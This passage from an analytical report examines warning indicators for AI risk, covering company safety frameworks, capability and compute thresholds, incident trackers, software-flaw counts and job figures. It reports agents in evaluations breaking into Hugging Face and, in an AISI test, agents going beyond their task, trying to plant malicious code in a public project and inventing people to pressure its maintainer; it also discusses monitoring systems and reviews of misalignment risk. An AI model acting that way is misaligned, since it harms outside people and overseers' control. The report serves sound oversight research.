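The case also partly supports general scores. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent of the hacking tasks, so the cuts removed only a sixth of the gain between the two models. Someone who knew only that K3.1 Pro was stronger overall would have guessed correctly that it was also much better at hacking.

The opposite change would be more worrying. A criminal group could train a mediocre model intensively on hacking, and the model's general score might stay mediocre. Zhu measured correlations across models whose developers mostly wanted them to be good at many things. Those correlations may not hold for a model trained for one purpose.

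Large exceptions occur even among ordinary models. One configuration of xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on a benchmark of professional work than Zhu's three factors predicted. Haznitrama and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.09 between a visual reasoning test and the average of eleven standard benchmarks. But they tested at most ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

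An agency that worries about hacking therefore needs a hacking test, however closely hacking scores have followed general scores so far.

But even a direct test measures ability, not harm. Zhu, Kearns and the others compared tests with other tests, and agreement between tests is no evidence that any of them predicts harm. If each benchmark had no correlation with later harm, the sum of their scores would have none either, however highly correlated the benchmarks were with one another. To find out whether a test predicts harm, researchers have to compare its scores with what later happens.

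## Capability and compute thresholds as warning indicators

AI developers already base expensive decisions on capability tests, although they have no record of catastrophes to check those tests against. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that gives a short list of abilities that would make a model dangerous and describes what the company will do when a model has them. Some laws rely mainly on one number, the amount of computation used to train a model.

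### The three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace the few world-leading experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- enough access and skill to sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of later AI models
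- the ability to automate the work of large teams of top researchers, starting with AI research itself

Anthropic's response depends on which threshold a model reaches. For basic weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include filters for dangerous requests and security against model theft. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. Before February 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did.

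OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for the risks of AI research and misaligned models. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind must use a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) to judge that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. It must also judge that the model is secure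 enough against theft.

None of the three frameworks fixes the number of tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a framework with four thresholds could depend on a handful of test results or on dozens. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify the deciding tests in advance. Google DeepMind combines test results with expert assessments and other information. Because staff judge the evidence as a whole instead of applying a formula, outsiders can't calculate how often a framework would miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

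The wording also leaves room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of twelve developers, including older versions of these three, on 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for setting numerical thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help counts as meaningful.

Even when companies give numbers, their thresholds for the same danger can differ widely. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if AI's own work is plausibly a major cause. According to the review, OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is met when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress from the same starting point, it would meet Anthropic's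 threshold but not OpenAI's.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations

A threshold set at the dangerous level gives no lead time if the developer learns only afterwards that a model has crossed it. Google DeepMind tries to avoid this with "early warning evaluations", which test specific ways a model could help cause severe harm. Each critical level has an alert threshold set below it, to allow for progress before the next full assessment.

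The gap between the alert and the critical level has to be at least as large as the progress expected between assessments. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by three points a month and the next full assessment is four months away. The alert then has to be at 68 or lower. If progress speeds up to six points a month, a model that scored 67 and raised no alert will reach 80 in just over two months, well before anyone assesses it again. The company would have to lower the alert to 56 or test every two months. (These numbers are invented, and real capabilities seldom rise so smoothly.)

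Google DeepMind says that it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the safety margin too small. It makes a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version has changed enough, rather than on a fixed schedule. To judge whether a version has changed enough, staff look at its size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may run a lighter set of the early-warning tests. Using general scores to decide when to run specific tests saves effort, but it could miss a model that has improved at one dangerous skill and little else.

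An alert leads to a closer examination, in which outside experts may take part, and then to a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level, the company may raise the alert threshold instead. That is a sensible way to correct a false alarm, but a company that does it after every alert could get used to a steady approach towards the critical level. Cold War analysts faced the same risk when they reset their idea of a normal Soviet naval presence. Outsiders could check for this if the company published each change and the reason for it.

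The early-warning system also predicts only that a model will reach another capability level. If the critical level is set in the wrong place, even a correct prediction may give no useful warning of harm.

### What happened when Astra neared a threshold

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools and applied its strictest security rules. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold on 18 August.

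OpenAI acted before it was certain. Its *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, reports that further tests confirmed the rating and made Astra the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. This case is good evidence that a threshold set in advance can change what a company does, even when the company has to give up a lot.

Besides the threshold, OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face by agents it was evaluating. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. So we can't tell from this case how much OpenAI would have done if a test result had been the only warning.

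The incident also exposed a gap in the framework, because a threshold designed mainly around model releases gave little protection against an accident in testing. OpenAI's rule about safeguards during development applies at the Critical level, and the company had not yet classified any model as Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its monitoring did not then cover all training and testing that involved tools.

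OpenAI has since built a monitoring system that looks more like a long list of indicators. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Having many checks is reasonable here because a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

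In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such a rule is a permanent precaution that does not depend on a warning.

### Short lists from other researchers

Companies have an interest in where their own thresholds lie, so proposals by other people are a useful comparison. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that should lead to strong safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the others are persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky is not entirely independent of the companies, though. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

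He deliberately kept the list short. To be included, a capability had to have a plausible route to harm, need safeguards that are hard to put in place, and be likely to emerge fairly soon. It also had to carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He left out some capabilities because another item on the list would serve as an early sign of them.

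The table compares the dangers for which Karnofsky and the three companies set separate thresholds.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage or stealth by AI systems | Yes | No | Tracked level only | No |

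The lists agree on weapons and AI research but on little else. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, the first area in which OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level, though Anthropic says it deals with some other risks through separate policies. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on one short list. Combining all four lists would give five dangers to watch, which is still manageable.

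None of these lists is a sparse set in the sense used in the argument for few indicators, because nobody chose the items by showing that they improve forecasts. Karnofsky based his list on conversations with company staff, government institutes and other experts, and on rough estimates of damage. He called the process far from sufficient and expected further analysis to change the list.

His most useful idea may be the "limit eval", the hardest test of a dangerous ability that someone could practically run. For example, an AI model could guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a biological weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier ones, such as written questions. A model that fails the easy test would almost certainly fail the hard one, but passing the easy test is much weaker evidence that it would pass the hard one.

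Suppose that ten of 100 models could pass the hard test. All ten pass the easy test, and so do half of the other 90. A model that fails the easy test is safe in this respect, and one that passes has an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous. Later, as models improve, 85 of the 90 less capable models also pass. A model that passes now has about an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous, hardly more than the 10 per cent we would assume without testing, and only five models can be ruled safe in this respect. Adding more easy questions would not help much, so the developer needs a harder test.

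Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, proposed only two thresholds, both about AI research. The thresholds came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. An AI developer reaches the lower threshold when it would lose more productivity by going without AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The higher threshold is AI that could, within about a year, improve itself or other AI to the point of causing a catastrophe, with less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training and help from only a handful of people.

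Even these two thresholds depend on a longer list of indicators. For the lower threshold, the paper suggests watching how much code AI agents write, how long a task they can complete and how helpful staff find them. For the higher one, it adds the pace of improvement in algorithms, controlled trials of how much AI speeds up employees, and progress on tests of dangerous abilities. It does not choose a single measure for the higher threshold because the relevant evidence is too varied to specify in advance.

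The five areas in the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues are reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing, and abilities that affect national security. Most of them correspond to a disagreement about the future of AI, so a planner could use the list to learn which view is turning out to be right. For example, if models kept improving as companies spent more on training, this would be evidence against the view that returns will diminish. The list would be much less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, partly because it puts hacking, biological weapons and autonomous operations into one area.

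### Should crossing a threshold force a response?

Karnofsky and RAND disagree about what to do with a short list. Karnofsky wants companies to commit in advance to delaying any model that has a certain capability until certain safeguards are in place. Some safeguards take years to prepare, so a developer that starts to discuss them only after a model becomes dangerous will be too late.

Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic trip wires partly because of past experience. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They also argue that the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what crossing it means, and that the best response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

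Governments' inaction after past milestones doesn't show that promises fail, because they had not promised to do anything when, for example, an AI system passed a bar exam. Their inaction may only show what happens without promises. OpenAI had made a promise about Critical capabilities, and it acted when Astra came close.

Anthropic's experience fits RAND's view better. The company now says that it can't specify the deciding tests, and it has given up its promise to act regardless of competitors, arguing that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by an AI governance research organisation, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That may be true, but a commitment that can be dropped when it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little assurance.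 The review of company frameworks found other cases of weakening, including xAI's removal of capability thresholds between its draft and final policies.

The two sides are closer in practice than the phrase "trip wire" suggests. RAND also recommends explicit triggers, but for reassessing plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. It also wants security policy to respond to demonstrated capabilities before a model is released. Karnofsky expected companies to revise their thresholds as they learned more.

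Whether a response should be automatic should depend more on how much harm a false alarm would do than on a general preference for rules or judgement. An automatic rule makes sense for a pause of a few hours, an extra test or a notice to the government. A company would be foolish to base a response that could cost billions on one test score, but it can still commit in advance to having a named person decide by a deadline and to publishing an explanation. Those commitments would make an inconvenient result harder to ignore, and they would not require the company to foresee every case.

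### Dangers that capability tests leave out

Harm also depends on how many people try to misuse a model, so the danger can triple if three times as many people try, even if the model's score on every test stays the same.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers do not commit to watching for such changes. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on this criterion. They tracked what their models could do, but not how capable attackers had become or how much easier it had become to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Meta scored 25 per cent. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 per cent, because its framework also considers information from sources other than model testing. The review's example was the company's progress in speeding up AI research, which is useful to know but gives no information about attackers.

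The gap is even larger for unfamiliar dangers. No developer scored above 10 per cent for having a process to find types of risk not already on its list, and nine of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for watching for new risks after release. This strongly supports the argument that short lists miss unexpected routes to harm, although the review graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

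Newer frameworks have improved somewhat. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on an AI system and what it can access, as well as on its capabilities, so the same model could cross the threshold after a company gave it more access. Google DeepMind says it tries to learn from incidents after release. Neither change requires a long list of triggers. A developer can keep a few thresholds and still collect a wide range of evidence about how close its models are to each one.

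### Training compute as a single trigger in law

Governments can't easily run companies' internal tests, so they have turned to a simpler indicator, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and the review of frameworks reports that they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their framework.

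Computation has several advantages as an indicator. A developer knows before training begins roughly how much it will use, so the indicator can give earlier warning than any test of a finished model. Two people with the same records should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. And because these laws mainly require testing, reporting and planning, a false alarm does much less harm than it would if crossing the threshold led to a ban.

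Compute thresholds are hard to rely on because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. If California counts operations in the same way, its threshold misses some of the models that most deserve attention, though Anthropic would still be subject to the law if it had trained even one larger model. It is also unclear from Kaplan's statement how many of the models below 10²⁶ exceeded the European limit of 10²⁵.

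A fixed compute threshold will miss more models as methods improve. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a developer could reproduce a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later, and with fewer than the European limit soon after that. The four-variable model of political instability similarly became less accurate after 2004. Lawmakers can lower the limit, but this would also catch more harmless models.

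Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a compute threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high, though he still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. RAND treats computing trends as one of the more reliable signals of AI progress, but notes that computing power alone is not enough to produce a capability. Total computation can be a good guide to the industry's direction but a poor one to a single model, since it doesn't reflect, for example, whether a developer has removed hacking material from the training data.

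Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute limit as posing systemic risk after considering other evidence, such as its capabilities and number of users. A developer above the limit can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Regulators can therefore use a single number to choose which models to examine first, and a longer list of indicators to correct that choice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar division, using the legal limits to comply with the law, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

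### A laboratory trial and an outside review

The best available check on the weapons thresholds is to test whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

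This result is a reason not to equate a model's knowledge with danger. A model may answer difficult written questions about biology and still be unable to help a beginner complete practical work. One realistic trial can be better evidence of whether it can help than many question sets, which supports the case for a few good indicators.

However, the trial can't establish that AI gave no help. If the two groups were the same size and one in ten novices would have finished the tasks without AI, a trial of 153 people would miss a true doubling of that rate more than half the time. Practical trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and by the end of the year the models they had tested were well over a year old. A developer that waited for such a trial before acting would have no lead time, so it also needs faster tests, even if they are less realistic. Hong and colleagues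 also studied only beginners doing biology, so their trial provides no evidence about hacking, sabotage or expert weapons programmes.

The best evidence on sabotage is an outside opinion from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because their training or Anthropic's safeguards had made them safe. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

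The argument for safety therefore depended mostly on the capability indicator. Anthropic's policy states that this argument may at first rely heavily on what models are unable to do. That reasoning stops working once the models become capable enough. Anthropic would then need evidence about whether its models try to deceive people and whether its monitoring would catch them, which another measure of capability would not provide.

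METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, which makes the reassuring result less informative. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that the risk was high before the review, and that the review had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a high risk and never gave false alarms. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of a high risk to about 5 per cent, which is limited reassurance when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

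After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who relied only on published indicators would have been too confident, however many there were. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves out information important for judging the risk. Otherwise, a review happens only if the company chooses to have one or its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, requests one.

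## AI incident trackers and measures of social disruption

Incident trackers can pick up dangers that no capability test covers, but the two best-known public ones draw most of their incidents from news reports. These are the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

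### How the two trackers collect reports

Anyone can submit a press report to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether to include it and then label it using standard lists of categories. One list has 70 criteria, mostly about the harm, and another has 18 about what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. The database uses a deliberately broad definition of an incident, and its examples include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that causes the arrest of an innocent person.

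Stanford University's AI Index put the database's total for 2024 at 233 incidents. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents had risen by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps updating its figures for past years, so a researcher who wanted to test whether the count had ever predicted anything would need each year's figure as it stood at the time.

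The OECD tracks AI incidents mostly with software. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on about 1,000 events that involve AI. Language models then classify both the events and their individual articles as incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which plausibly could have, or unrelated news. Each event takes the label that most of its articles received. Another model writes a summary, fills in details such as the country and type of harm, and checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

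The OECD's description gives two figures for the incidents and hazards that remain at the end, around 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another. That is roughly 3,700 to 11,000 a year, at least 15 times the AI Incident Database's total for 2024. The OECD's count is higher mostly because it includes hazards as well as incidents, and because software can process far more news than a group of editors can read.

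The method can also create trends that don't reflect changes in the incidents themselves. In November 2024 the OECD changed how it classifies events, and it has been reprocessing the older ones. Until it finishes, comparisons across that date mix two methods. The OECD also adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long scandal can raise the count several times.

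Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have little to do with the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers. According to MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify them, about half were intentional and only 2 per cent happened before the AI system's release. MIT's *Incident timeline* shows that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and that the share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. If the total number of incidents doubles, the most likely reason is an increase in deepfakes and scams.

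### Twenty-nine fields, seven of them compulsory

The OECD also wants people to report incidents directly, so it had to decide how much to ask them. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four sources: the two trackers, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, and an OECD website on product recalls. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four sources, then added 19 they considered essential.

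Only seven of the resulting 29 fields are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that developed it are optional.

It makes sense to require few fields, because people who face a long form may give up, and a victim often doesn't know which model a company used. But the optional fields are the ones a warning system needs most. Analysts need dates to calculate a trend, and they need the system's name to notice that five small accidents in five countries involved the same model. The gaps won't be random either, because a company has more reason to leave out its product's name when the accident is embarrassing.

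The framework resembles the compromise of collecting many indicators and deciding on few. But its designers included fields because existing forms already used them or because they seemed relevant, whereas a forecaster would choose fields that helped to predict later harm. Nobody could have tested in 2025 which fields predicted harm, since the reports did not exist yet. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to try the framework and allow them to make more fields compulsory. An authority that wanted early warning could start by making the date and the name of the system compulsory.

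### How incidents can double while AI gets safer

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports.

An incident count can double because people use AI more, because AI has become more dangerous, or because journalists are more interested in it. In this invented example, people use AI five times as much in the second year as in the first.

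| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Reported incidents per billion uses | 20 | 8 |

The number of reported incidents has doubled, but the rate per use has fallen by 60 per cent. The true fall could be larger if journalists reported a greater share of incidents in the second year. If they reported one in ten in the first year and one in five in the second, there were 2,000 incidents each year, and the rate per use fell by 80 per cent.

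New reporting rules can raise incident counts, just as new interest from the press can. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. The systems differ in which events people must report, whether there is also a voluntary channel, and how they treat near misses. A country that starts to require reports of near misses will see its count jump that year, however safe its AI systems are.

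The rate is not always the better indicator. It suits someone deciding whether to use a product, who wants to know the risk per use. But a government worried about catastrophe cares about the total risk, so a falling rate would falsely reassure it. In the example, if the chance of a catastrophe per use falls by 60 per cent while use grows fivefold, the total risk doubles.

Uses of AI are also hard to count, since companies publish few comparable figures. The OECD has instead tried measuring incidents as a share of all AI-related news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the OECD's monitor, reports that this share is stable even though the number of incidents is rising. The measure corrects for how much journalists write about AI but not for how much people use it, so a stable share does not show whether AI is becoming safer.

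### What 100,000 software flaws show

Computer security has a much better record to learn from, because security firms count both the flaws that people find and the ones that criminals and spies then exploit. Most publicly known software flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in entries to people using AI to search for flaws.

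| | All of 2025 | 2026 to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws in the catalogue | 48,150 | 100,222 |
| Flaws newly listed as exploited | 884 | 1,363 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The figure of 884 comes from VulnCheck (2026). The figure of 48,150 comes from a different count, whose total for 2026 was 97,664, slightly below VulnCheck's. The difference does not affect the comparison much.

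VulnCheck describes the share of flaws that are exploited as stable at about 1.4 per cent. It has been stable during 2026, but *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that it was 2.7 per cent in late 2023. Neither a stable nor a falling share is reassuring here, because the number of exploited flaws has risen. With almost seven weeks of the year left, it was already 54 per cent above the 2025 total. Allowing for the shorter period, attackers were exploiting new flaws about 1.8 times as fast as in 2025.

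Garrity counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month. That leaves 868 for the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. The share of catalogued flaws that were exploited hardly changed, because the catalogue was growing just as fast. Someone who watched only that percentage would have missed that the monthly number of exploited flaws had more than doubled.

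Some of this jump could come from better detection, since the lists record when someone noticed an attack, not when it began. But a separate count by Google also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, which is a monthly rate about two thirds higher (Greig, 2026, in *Google*).

The number of flaws in the catalogue is harder to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, avoids dividing exploited flaws by the total because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that some cataloguers have been entering old records. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that people are also examining software they used to ignore, so part of the rise reflects better visibility rather than worse software.

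Even so, each series is useful as a warning. The total can be used to spot overwork among the people who have to fix flaws. In October the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool, stopped accepting private reports of minor flaws because so many were arriving. The number exploited comes closest to measuring actual harm, but it lags because attacks may come months after a flaw becomes public. Defenders can use the typical delay to judge how much time they have, and Garrity found that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. The share is useful mainly to a security team deciding how many flaws need urgent attention.

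The total may also have given early warning of the attacks. In the first half of 2026, new flaws rose by 45 per cent over the previous six months, and exploited flaws by only 10 per cent. Garrity concluded that the effect of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest", but cautioned that it was too early to know whether exploitation would catch up. Exploitation then rose sharply. One episode does not validate the total as a predictor, but researchers could test the relationship properly because dozens of new events occur every month.

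So far, flaws found with AI do not seem especially dangerous. Of the 1,061 such flaws that Garrity could identify, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent.

### What one serious event can show

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an accident during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In ten of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and took action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,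 and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. This case seems to be one of the two incidents behind Jen Easterly's proposal for a weekly AI risks council.

AISI lists 19 unsanctioned actions but says that most were part of a single line of activity by one agent, so a tracker would probably record the whole episode as one entry. Under the OECD's definitions, it might count only as a hazard. A few extra deepfakes that week would have changed the tracker's total more. No public tracker would have included the episode if AISI had not disclosed it.

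Yet the event was much more informative than one more entry in a count. Before July, a developer could have argued that a model would not deceive strangers unless someone told it to, and this event refuted that. It also showed which defences worked. A careful human stopped the malicious code, but AISI's general security monitoring took three days to notice the agents because nobody had built monitoring for the test itself. AISI could start building that monitoring at once, without waiting to learn whether such events were becoming more common.

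A single event is a poor guide to frequency, though. AISI used Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in 43 runs, which included nine of the ten runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so 21 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the rate. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

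Investigators can learn more by studying the causes of an incident and looking for similar cases. An October follow-up by AISI examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. After four separate incidents in its own testing, Anthropic searched past transcripts for signs of internet access, had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in hacking tests where a mistake had connected the model to the open internet, so the relevant rate is incidents per test of that type, which could be far higher than four in 9.2 million.

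### Late-2026 job figures as warnings

Disruption dashboards have a different weakness. Governments have measured employment carefully for decades, but many things besides AI affect it. The table compares four indicators for the United States.

| Indicator | Reading | Leads or lags? | What else moves it? | Has it forecast anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% in November 2026 | Lags | Interest rates, people leaving the workforce | Signals recessions after they start, with a false alarm in 2024 |
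| Payrolls | Down 6,000 in November 2026 | Moves with the economy | Interest rates, government hiring | Helps to date recessions, not to predict them |
| Layoffs that companies attribute to AI | 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026 | May lead slightly | How companies prefer to explain cuts | No known test |
| Yale Budget Lab's measure of occupational change | No discernible disruption by late 2025 | Lags | Ageing, the pandemic, older trends | No known test |

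The US lost jobs in November, but its unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point to 4%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to about 178,000 people leaving the workforce. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so if all 178,000 had been looking, their departure would explain the whole fall. AI could therefore push many people out of work permanently while the unemployment rate fell.

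The best-known warning rule based on unemployment, devised by the economist Claudia Sahm, signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. The rule is designed to identify a recession soon after it begins, so it gives little or no advance warning. In the summer of 2024 it signalled a recession when there was none.

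Payrolls are more sensitive but much noisier. Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs in November, but employers cut 6,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that the government also revised its estimate of September's job gains from 60,000 to 3,000. Sampling error alone can shift a month's figure by more than 100,000. Analysts disagreed about whether the November report was bad. One whom Rainey quotes called it "awesomely strong", arguing that an economy near full employment has few people left to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers were reacting to high interest rates and inflation.

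Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a more specific indicator. The total of 208,000 comes from Goldman Sachs, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, too few to detect in payroll figures with an error of over 100,000. Companies often announce cuts before anyone leaves, which gives this indicator a little lead time. But a chief executive may prefer to tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary than that sales are poor. The count also misses jobs that companies never advertise, such as graduate jobs at a firm that now uses AI for that work. It doesn't subtract the jobs that AI creates either. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

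The Budget Lab at Yale University built an index to look for disruption from AI. The index adds up how far each occupation's share of all workers has moved since a starting date, in either direction, and halves the total. Suppose that out of every 100 workers, clerks fall from 50 to 47, programmers fall from 30 to 29 and nurses rise from 20 to 24. The changes add up to eight, so the index is 4 per cent, which is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the original shares.

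The lab compares the change since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 with the changes after the arrival of computers and the internet. In October 2025 it found no discernible disruption. The comparison is a sensible way to judge whether a number is unusual. But the index rises only after people have changed jobs, and it rises just as much when their reasons are unrelated to AI. It would also miss a collapse that hit all occupations equally.

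An indicator of AI use might give earlier warning of job losses, because companies presumably start using AI for a task before they cut the staff who did it. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by type of work. But a change in Claude's customers would change the index even if AI use in the economy stayed the same, and no published test appears to show that the index predicts job losses.

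### How weights change a composite score

If a dashboard's designers want to combine such indicators into one score, they have to choose weights. The November jobs report shows how much can depend on that choice. Unemployment fell by 0.1 points, which looks like an improvement, but monthly payroll growth fell by 150,000, from 144,000 to −6,000. Adding these changes together requires a common scale. Suppose a typical monthly change is 0.1 points for unemployment and 75,000 jobs for payroll growth, and the designers divide each change by that amount. On a scale where higher means more disruption, unemployment then scores −1 and payrolls score +2.

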